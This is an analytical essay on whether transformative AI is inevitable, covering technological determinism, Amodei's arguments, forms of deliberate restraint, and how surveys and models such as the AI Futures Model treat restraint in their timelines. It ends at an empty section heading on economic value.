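# Whether transformative AI is inevitable, and how takeoff scenarios treat deliberate restraint

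## What it means to call transformative AI inevitable

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Many forecasters, and many people inside those companies, treat only the timing of its arrival as uncertain, and some of them call it inevitable. If nothing can stop or slow the technology, a law or treaty meant to do so is futile, and governments should prepare for what is coming. If people can slow it, they have to decide whether they want to. Some would slow it only long enough to make it safe, while others think nobody should build it at all.

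### The basic terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016, Karnofsky defined it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* as, roughly, AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who met the definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstood it. The bar is easy to set too low, because a product can have a billion users and still change society far less than the steam engine did.

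Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Both terms describe what a system can do. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, for example on the global economy or on state power, according to *Transformative AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong. A system that did only medical and materials research, but did it superbly, might therefore transform the world without being AGI. An AGI might also change little if a government kept it locked in a laboratory. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs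 in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI that is good at AI research helps build a successor that is even better at it. Amodei wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic, where AI wrote much of the code, and that within a year or two one generation of AI might be building the next by itself. A slow takeoff, spread over many years, would give governments more time to react.

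A forecast states how likely something is, usually by a given date. A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption is true, for example that no government intervenes. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its author need not think the most likely. Amodei's essay contains a forecast and a scenario a few paragraphs apart. He forecasts "a very strong chance" of powerful AI within the next few years. In his scenario, he asks the reader to suppose that fifty million geniuses materialise somewhere in the world around 2027, and to think about them as a national security adviser would. The scenario would still be useful if nothing like it happened in 2027. But a scenario has to follow one course of events, and readers easily remember a vivid one as a prediction.

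### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls transformative AI inevitable may mean any of these:

- Someone will build it eventually.
- Someone will build it by a given date.
- It will come whatever anyone chooses.
- People could choose otherwise, and no one will.

Each needs different evidence, and it is easy to defend a modest claim from the list and then draw conclusions from a bolder one.

The easiest version of the claim to believe is that transformative AI will arrive eventually. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this depend on two conditions: that current trends in technology continue indefinitely, and that superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects even this version, arguing that AGI is impossible at any date.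 Even if Bostrom's conditions hold, the claim tells us very little, because it sets no limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) notes that human extinction is also "inevitable" in this sense, if only on thermodynamic grounds.

Borretti makes the word "inevitable" more precise by attaching a number of years to it. Something is "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years, so a person might hold that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. This is a stronger claim than eventual arrival, which means only that the probability of arrival approaches 1 as the number of years grows without limit. If something is n-inevitable, that probability is already close to 1 at year n. A technology could therefore be certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive within a decade.

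Transformative AI can be certain to arrive eventually even if human choices can move the date by decades. Suppose that in every year in which it does not yet exist, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds it. The chance of arrival within n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is under 10 per cent over ten years, reaches 50 per cent after 69 years, and exceeds 99.99 per cent over a thousand years, which is inevitable by any ordinary standard. If a policy halves the yearly chance, arrival is still certain in the long run, but the chance takes about 138 years to reach 50 per cent. Nobody thinks the real yearly chance is constant, and many would put it far higher, but human choices can still affect the date under other numbers. For the same reason, "it will happen someday" does not imply "so we might as well do it now", an inference Borretti compares to wondering why one shouldn't die today,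 since one will die someday.

The claim that AI will come whatever anyone chooses resembles an ancient argument known as the idle argument. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, the doctor cannot help. Either way, there is no use in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that the recovery is fated together with the steps that lead to it, so the man recovers partly because he calls the doctor. Even a convinced determinist should therefore reject the literal claim about AI, since an AI model exists only because people raised the money, made the chips and ran the training. This reasoning does not refute a narrower claim, that no single company or country can prevent AI's arrival because the others would carry on. But even if that is true, all of them together may be able to stop.

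The remaining claim is that people could choose otherwise but won't. This is a prediction about what people will do, like a prediction that a parliament won't raise a tax, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. Borretti denies that AGI is inevitable within a few years, partly because so few people do the work. By his count, effectively two companies, both in one city, are building the most capable AI, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to improve it slightly. He asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is able to stop AI, but a weaker reply to the claim that the few people able to stop it don't want to.

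In public debate, people often confuse the claim that AI development cannot be stopped with the claim that it will not be. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often suggested AI development was unavoidable and argued from this that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal started from the same assumption and concluded that attempts to pause development were unfeasible. But a senator's prediction that no law will slow AI is partly a prediction about how senators will vote.

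### Technological determinism

The idea that AI will come regardless draws on an older theory, technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes two forms of it. In the strong form, technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum remains the main force. The theory covers both where technologies come from and what they do to people, but the question of inevitability mainly concerns where they come from.

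Fisher and Severini trace the history of strong determinism about AI. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was certain. He meant a break in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge wrote that how it would come about could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism in which each technology grows exponentially and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a steeper successor always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil extended this pattern from the Big Bang through the evolution of brains to a singularity in the 2040s, and called it our "destiny".

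Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replied that many of these trends are better understood as S-curves that will flatten. Fisher and Severini criticize Modis as well as Kurzweil. Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of people, but in the United States the figure is now about 92 per cent. Their criticism of both men seems right, because fitting a curve to past data doesn't explain why the trend continued. One plausible explanation is that a great many people decided to pay for the next chip factory.

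Jedlička prefers an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*: technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. People also choose to open the door, and much writing about AI futures leaves out both choices. Jedlička cites a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity, on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. That is fine as a conditional result, but as a forecast it leaves out every government, voter and investor who might object. Jedlička grants that determinism has its uses, since physical and energy limits do rule some futures out.

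Competition is enough for weak determinism, even if machines have no will of their own. If firms or armies that adopt a technology always beat those that decline it, eventually only adopters remain, however freely each of them chose. Whether AI works like this depends on incentives, and a prominent recent case for inevitability from inside the industry rests largely on the claim that it does.

### Amodei's argument

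Towards the end of his essay Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people first learned to control fire. He called the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". Amodei runs a company that is building it, so he has both inside knowledge and an interest. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared an earlier essay of Amodei's with one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and found that both present AGI's arrival as part of a historical progression that no one decides on. Barkett attributes this to the position the two firms occupy more than to the personalities of their leaders. Two essays are a thin basis for that, and in any case the motives behind a claim do not settle whether it is true. Amodei gives reasons, and they come to five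 premises:

- The recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power.
- If one company does not build it, others will, nearly as fast.
- If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.
- The economic and military value is too great to give up. Amodei puts the money alone at trillions of dollars a year.
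- No meaningful mechanism exists to enforce a limit.

The remark about the transistor concerns whether transformative AI will eventually arrive. It is qualified by "probably" and gives no date, and transistors have already existed for almost eighty years. The remark about slowing predicts what companies and governments can bring themselves to do in the near future, and the transistor does not support it. That prediction depends on the five premises, which build on one another. If the recipe is simple, many can follow it, so one company's abstention achieves little and only a joint stop would help. A joint stop then fails because the prize is large and nobody can police the deal. If the ingredients are scarce, though, few can follow even a simple recipe, and the argument is weaker.

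Amodei comes close to saying so. He allows for "a slight moderation" in the pace, in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully, with a common legal framework for their own companies. This works only if a group of states can withhold computing power. And if export controls can hold back a rival great power for years, slowing AI is possible in at least one case. Amodei therefore rules out only a slowdown that the rivals would accept, which is a narrower claim than his words suggest.

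He also disclaims certainty at the start of the essay and concedes that AI's exponential improvement might not continue. Six months later, he signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Whether his premises are true doesn't depend on what he now thinks, and the following sections test them.

### What restraint can mean

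"Stopping" and "slowing" cover a wide range of policies, and an argument against one may not apply to another. Broadly, restraint is a deliberate choice to slow, limit, steer or stop the development of more capable AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) uses the narrower term "capability restraint" for the ability to do this when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) The examples in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) include caution by a single developer, government enforcement, protests, boycotts, and limits on money, talent or computing power.

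The main division is between individual and collective restraint. Individual restraint is what one company or country does alone, and Carlsmith describes two forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to work on safety for as long as it stays in front. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will. But burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as the lead lasts, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers still creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

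In collective restraint, several companies or countries hold back because of agreement, law or pressure. A government can impose restraint on every company in its country at once, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about that, though still rather pessimistic. No international body has a government's powers, and he is not sure one should. International restraint ranges from a treaty that every state joins freely to a regime that one state forces on the rest. Amodei's moderation combines these approaches. Pressure on rivals gives democracies a lead, they use up that lead by slowing down, and domestic law stops their own companies from racing one another.

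Any collective scheme depends on verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping to the agreement. Most proposals start from compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, is much harder to observe or prevent. It also lets developers do more with any compute that escapes the limits.

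Forms of restraint also differ in whether they provide a way for development to resume. Carlsmith calls a plain halt to further progress "red-lighting". A staged regime combines red-lighting with continued safety research and "green-lighting", the approval of a further step once developers have met a safety standard. Carlsmith favours the staged regime because he doubts that a halt could last for decades and thinks a plan with no route to approval is less likely to be adopted. The standards would apply again at every new level of capability, so the regime doesn't depend on a single pause solving the problem permanently.

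However, a staged regime would require rival states to judge one another's systems together, which Carlsmith thinks would be hard to do without also sharing algorithms and other secrets. A plain halt postpones that difficulty, but if it starts to fail after a year or two, states will still have to decide what counts as safe enough to proceed, with less time to do so.

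## What AI forecasts assume about human choices

Forecasters who estimate the probability of AI reaching some level by a certain date treat restraint in different ways. Some state that they assume nobody slows development down. Some use a method that has no way to account for restraint. Others estimate the chance that governments or companies will intervene and include it in the published probability. These figures all look alike, so a reader who doesn't check the wording may mistake a forecast that assumes no restraint for a prediction of what will happen.

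### How restraint affects a probability

Suppose A means that AGI arrives by a given date, and R means that companies or governments substantially restrain AI development before then. The overall chance of arrival is

P(A) = P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | no R) × P(no R)

where P(R) is the chance of restraint, P(A | R) is the chance of arrival if restraint happens, and P(A | no R) is the chance of arrival if it doesn't. Say a forecaster gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 without restraint and a 20 per cent chance with it, and thinks restraint has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, or 62 per cent.

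If a newspaper reports the 80 per cent as the chance of AGI by 2040, its figure is 18 points too high. Omitting the 20 per cent figure matters more, because readers then have no sign that human choices affect the odds, let alone that the forecaster thinks AGI is four times as likely to arrive by then without restraint as with it.

For AGI to be inevitable by 2040 whatever anyone chooses, its probability would have to be close to 100 per cent both with and without restraint. If both probabilities were 50 per cent, restraint would make no difference, but AGI would not be inevitable. The claim that people could stop AI but won't requires a probability near 100 per cent without restraint, and a chance of restraint near zero. The probability with restraint could then be anything, even zero.

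Forecasters who hold these different positions can publish the same overall probability. A forecaster who thinks restraint is useless, and so has no reason to care about a treaty, might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 62 per cent with or without restraint. The forecaster in the example publishes the same 62 per cent but has a strong reason to care about a treaty.

The formula can also mislead because governments are more likely to act when AGI looks close. The cases in which they act may therefore be mostly cases in which AGI was about to arrive anyway, and P(A | R) could then be high even if restraint always caused a delay. Someone deciding on a policy needs to know what restraint would change in given circumstances, which is a causal question. Restraint can also start late or end early, so it isn't really a yes-or-no event.

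Leaving restraint out can be reasonable. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately leaves out government interventions so that policymakers can test their ideas against each future, and it notes that this does not make the risks it describes inevitable. A newer set from the UK government, *AI Scenarios 2030*, leaves out only intervention by the UK itself. Scenarios are not forecasts, but a forecaster can also leave restraint out, as long as the assumption is always stated with the forecast.

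### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

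The clause makes 2047 a conditional forecast, but it is hard to tell what the condition excludes. A nuclear war surely counts as a major negative disruption. It is less clear whether a treaty capping the size of training runs does, partly because of the word "negative". Respondents who regard such a treaty as a setback to science would leave it out of their forecasts, while those who would welcome it might take it into account. The figure therefore probably excludes some restraint and includes the rest, in unknown proportions.

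The researchers worded the condition differently for 39 individual tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. A task counted as feasible if any of the richest labs could build a system for it in under a year, and respondents had to ignore whether a lab "would choose to". This wording excludes only the final decision to build the system. The forecast date still depends on earlier choices, because a lab can be a year away from a result only if somebody paid for the earlier research.

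Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, but left out the clause about disruption. The 50 per cent date was 2116, almost seventy years later than the date for the first question, although the two outcomes are nearly the same. Respondents may have been allowing for wars, laws and other interruptions, and Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible cause of the gap. They also suggest that considering specific occupations just beforehand, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have changed respondents' expectations, and that some respondents may have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be able to do the work.

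Small wording changes had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities gave it the same chance within 17 years. Testing the effect of the clause about disruption would require showing it to a random half of respondents and keeping everything else the same.

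Writers who cite the survey often omit the clause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the 2047 median in its summary without the clause. It also states that the forecast for occupations requires economic deployment, though respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also omits the clause when it reports a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

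Soon afterwards, though, Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that includes an explicit condition about restraint. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if "we keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that take possible restraint into account. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel how likely it was that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with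 an outstanding record of predicting world events) both answered 80 per cent.

The other 20 per cent covers every way AGI might fail to appear, including technical failure, excessive cost, war, a ban that holds, and even a government that builds AGI but keeps it off the market. An expert who thinks AGI is technically easy but politically doubtful could give the same 80 per cent as an expert who thinks the reverse.

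The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional, because the institute asked when AGI would arrive if it arrived before 2100. Multiplying the even chance of arrival by 2050 by the 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent. On the panel's figures, the overall chance passes 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, but it does mean that the panel does not think AGI more likely than not by 2050.

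Forecasts on open prediction platforms, where anyone can post one, usually include the effects of restraint too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In February 2025 the median forecast was mid-2030. A participant who expects a moratorium should give a later date, because the forecast is for when the system actually appears. But the median might come from people who thought a moratorium was unlikely, or from people who never considered one.

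Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for this reason. They argue that an official who is given a 20 per cent chance of some event learns little about whether a particular action would change it, so forecasters should estimate how timelines differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. A platform could ask for one date if the United States and China agree to limit training and another if they don't. The drawback is that only one of the two forecasts could ever be scored against events, but readers would at least see how much the participants think an agreement would change the date.

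### From brain comparisons to the AI Futures Model

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI from the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarizes the history of this approach in the post that introduced the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Early versions compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison to predict AGI in 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040.

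In the 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and how much more each unit of compute would achieve as algorithms improved. Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was 2050. This kind of calculation finds the year in which a large enough training run becomes possible. As the AI Futures Project outlines it, the method ignores restraint because it has no step at which anyone decides whether to go ahead with the run.

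Tom Davidson kept Cotra's way of setting the target in his takeoff model and added a feedback loop. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more compute AI would need to go from automating 20 per cent of them to all of them. Each newly automated task adds to the total research effort, which produces more efficient software. That software gets more out of the available compute, so AI can automate more tasks. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last, which slows the loop.

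With Davidson's settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. Users could represent a slowdown in these models by entering lower growth in compute or research effort. But according to the AI Futures Project, no government in the models reacts to AI's new capabilities.

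The AI Futures Project based its model on measurements of AI itself instead of a comparison with the brain. The model starts from "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. It extends this trend to an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then estimates the time to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the company's human researchers obsolete, and from there to superintelligence. Measurements support only some of the model's settings and the rest are guesses, so the group ran it many times with different settings.

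The group's members allow that growth could be slower, for example because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, also moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and because AI companies might run short of data. The obstacles these forecasters discussed were shortages companies might face, and did not include government prohibitions.

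*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two more measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up their software engineers). For uplift, the update subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5. These measures may well give a better estimate of when companies could automate their coding if they carried on as before, but they don't help predict whether companies will carry on.

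By November the group had shortened its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This is consistent with their forecast, since they predict what will happen without restraint partly to persuade people to exercise it. But the second half of their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition that there is no deliberate slowdown.

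Turning this into an overall probability requires an estimate of how likely restraint is. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by members of the same group about a race between AI companies, gives one in words, calling major government intervention "unlikely" before anyone builds an automated research engineer. That may be right, but it is a forecast about politics, and measurements of coding ability provide little evidence for it.

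Forecasts of takeoff speed add further conditions. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that superintelligence would arrive about a year after a superhuman coder, with wide margins of error. They assumed that the coder existed in March 2027 and that training compute did not increase afterwards. Their estimate is about what happens after takeoff begins, so it can't be evidence that takeoff will begin.

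### Why trends include past policy

All these recent models rely on trends, and some forecasters only extend a trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increased "effective compute" by more than ten times a year. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run added another factor of three, for a total of more than thirty times a year.

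Such numbers depend on human choices as well as on the technology. Compute grew at that rate because companies kept buying chips, investors kept funding the purchases, local authorities let the companies build data centres, and no government stopped the largest training runs. Forecasters who extend the line to 2030 assume that all of this will continue. If a strict international limit had come into force in 2015, the line would be flatter, and forecasters who extended it would expect AGI later.

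The trend line also includes the effects of restraint that did occur, such as US export controls on advanced chips. It therefore shows how AI developed under the laws and investment decisions of a particular period, not how AI develops when nobody interferes. Anyone who extends the line is predicting that those laws and decisions won't change much.

AI researchers agree that progress depends on inputs that people can supply or withhold. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine the previous decade with one of five inputs halved: research effort, funding, work on training data, progress in algorithms, or the fall in computing costs. The respondents thought that halving any of these would have slowed AI substantially, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it most. Suspiciously many answered that it would have made no difference or that all progress would have vanished,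 so some had probably misunderstood the question.

The AI Futures Project's history includes a simpler extrapolation that illustrates the problem. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is close to the current output of the world economy. The group gives this method some weight but admits it is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Growth can level off because companies run out of customers, but governments would presumably also intervene long before AI companies took in most of the world's income.

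This weakens long-range trend forecasts more than short-range ones. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and its members would not confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years. Because laws and treaties take time, it is usually sensible to assume that policy will stay roughly the same over the next year or two. Assuming this over twenty years is a bold political prediction, which few people who extrapolate a trend intend to make.

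### What the recent record tests

Forecasters who assumed that the trends would continue have recently done better than those who expected them to fade. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. They may have done well partly because they were forecasting their own plans.

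Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

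Todd blames his errors mainly on treating a speed-up that began in 2024 as possibly temporary. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI progress followed the new one.

Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a shorter period and reports smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly the result. The notable errors were again underestimates, with the median 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

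This is good evidence of momentum. Several plausible reasons for expecting a slowdown, such as a return to the older trend or a gap between test problems and original mathematics, mattered less than forecasters thought. Timelines for AI progress that still rely on them are probably too long.

However, no law or agreement halted frontier training during those eighteen months. The results therefore test forecasts of what happens without strong restraint, which is P(A | no R) in the formula. They provide almost no evidence about P(A | R), since nobody tried strong restraint. They provide a little evidence about P(R), because companies and governments let development continue while AI improved quickly. But eighteen months is a short time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty, and companies and governments may react differently to the newest results than they did to earlier ones.

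Faster progress could even make AGI less likely to arrive by a given date. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example reads Todd's findings and raises the chance of AGI by 2040 without restraint from 80 to 95 per cent. If nothing else changes, the overall chance rises from 62 to 72.5 per cent. But if the same progress alarms governments enough to raise the chance of restraint from 30 to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to 57.5 per cent. It might not fall that far, because restraint that begins when AI is already very capable has less time to work, which would raise the 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 with restraint.

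## Whether every useful technology gets built

People have not built every useful technology they had the chance to build. But in 2019 Sam Altman told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely calls this a Silicon Valley mantra in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). If Altman is right about technology in general, forecasters can largely ignore restraint, because nobody will hold back for long from building anything that is both possible and useful.

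### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated the idea carefully and named it the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible, in this sense, if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

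The condition concerns research as a whole. If a treaty permanently ended AI research while chip design, neuroscience and mathematics carried on, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would still predict superintelligence if superintelligence is possible. Bostrom argues that progress elsewhere eventually opens an indirect route, or makes the neglected direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Only something like extinction, a lasting collapse of civilisation or the end of research in general would make the condition false.

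Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A ban on superintelligence that held forever would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail is circular. The point about tiny efforts is a good reason to expect any ban to become harder to keep, but it describes a tendency, and Bostrom himself suggests that someone might accept the general idea and look for exceptions.

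The conjecture also sets no date. Bostrom allows that funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, and that people may never use a capability they have. He also allows that the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time, or not at all, if history were rerun. A forecast for the coming decades therefore needs separate evidence about how reliably people build a valuable technology soon after it becomes feasible.

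### Simultaneous invention

Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which is some of the best evidence that technologies arrive once the conditions for them exist. "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), by the law professor Mark Lemley, reviews this and later studies and concludes that two or more teams working independently produced almost every significant new technology. For example, Alexander Graham Bell filed for a telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, and at least eight people developed steamboats at about the same time. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes the history of several inventions, including Watt's steam engine and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but many other cases remain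 even if it is right about those.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in 1961 that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish, who made many discoveries that were still unknown when he died and that other scientists then made again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem.

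Merton based his claim on 264 cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested it on more than 40 million journal articles. The study looked for papers that displaced an older one, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old. It counted a multiple discovery when several papers independently displaced the same reference. Breakthroughs mostly came in such groups, as Merton expected. However, two papers can make the same predecessor obsolete without having found the same thing, so this is weaker evidence than two patent filings for the telephone. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, adds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big and less common for the rest. AGI is clearly an idea people know will be big.

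This research supports the view that no single inventor is essential, and AI seems to fit the pattern. *On Inevitability* describes the leading companies adopting the same methods in the same years, first larger training runs, then synthetic data, then reinforcement learning, while their researchers moved between companies. If any one of these companies had never existed, the others would probably have built similar systems a little later.

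Inventors may be indispensable as a group even if each one is replaceable. Merton's conditions include the attention of many investigators, and Lemley's explanations for simultaneous invention include consumer demand and cheaper materials. A law or a collapse in funding can remove those conditions for every inventor at once. Lists of multiple inventions also include only inventions that somebody made, so we can't use them to count the useful ideas that everybody neglected.

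Some useful ideas were neglected for a long time. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, points out that ancient societies on different continents developed technologies in a similar order with little or no contact. But some societies never adopted technologies they were able to adopt. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the examples of the wheel in Mesoamerican civilisations and the phonetic alphabet in China. This kind of convergence also happens over centuries, a timescale too coarse to help with a forecast for 2040.

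### Whether AGI is possible at all

The completion conjecture covers only possible technologies, so it has no bearing on AGI if AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that AGI will never be possible. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers reaches a similar practical conclusion in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers had earlier argued that hardware limits such as the speed of light and the removal of heat would stop progress "within a couple of years", after perhaps a hundredfold further gain. A commenter on *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* quoted that passage and found it shocking that anyone would rule out a thousandfold speed-up for a century.

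AI's recent results in mathematics are strong evidence against the prediction of an early plateau. They are weaker evidence against impossibility in principle, since success in mathematics doesn't prove that machines can do every cognitive task. But each new success removes an example sceptics could once have given of what machines can't do. And AI could be transformative without matching every human ability. Technical impossibility is therefore a weak reason to expect that transformative AI won't arrive.

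*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* bases its estimate only partly on technical obstacles. A separate condition it lists for AGI by that date is that people don't deliberately slow AI down once they see where it is heading.

### The argument from economic value

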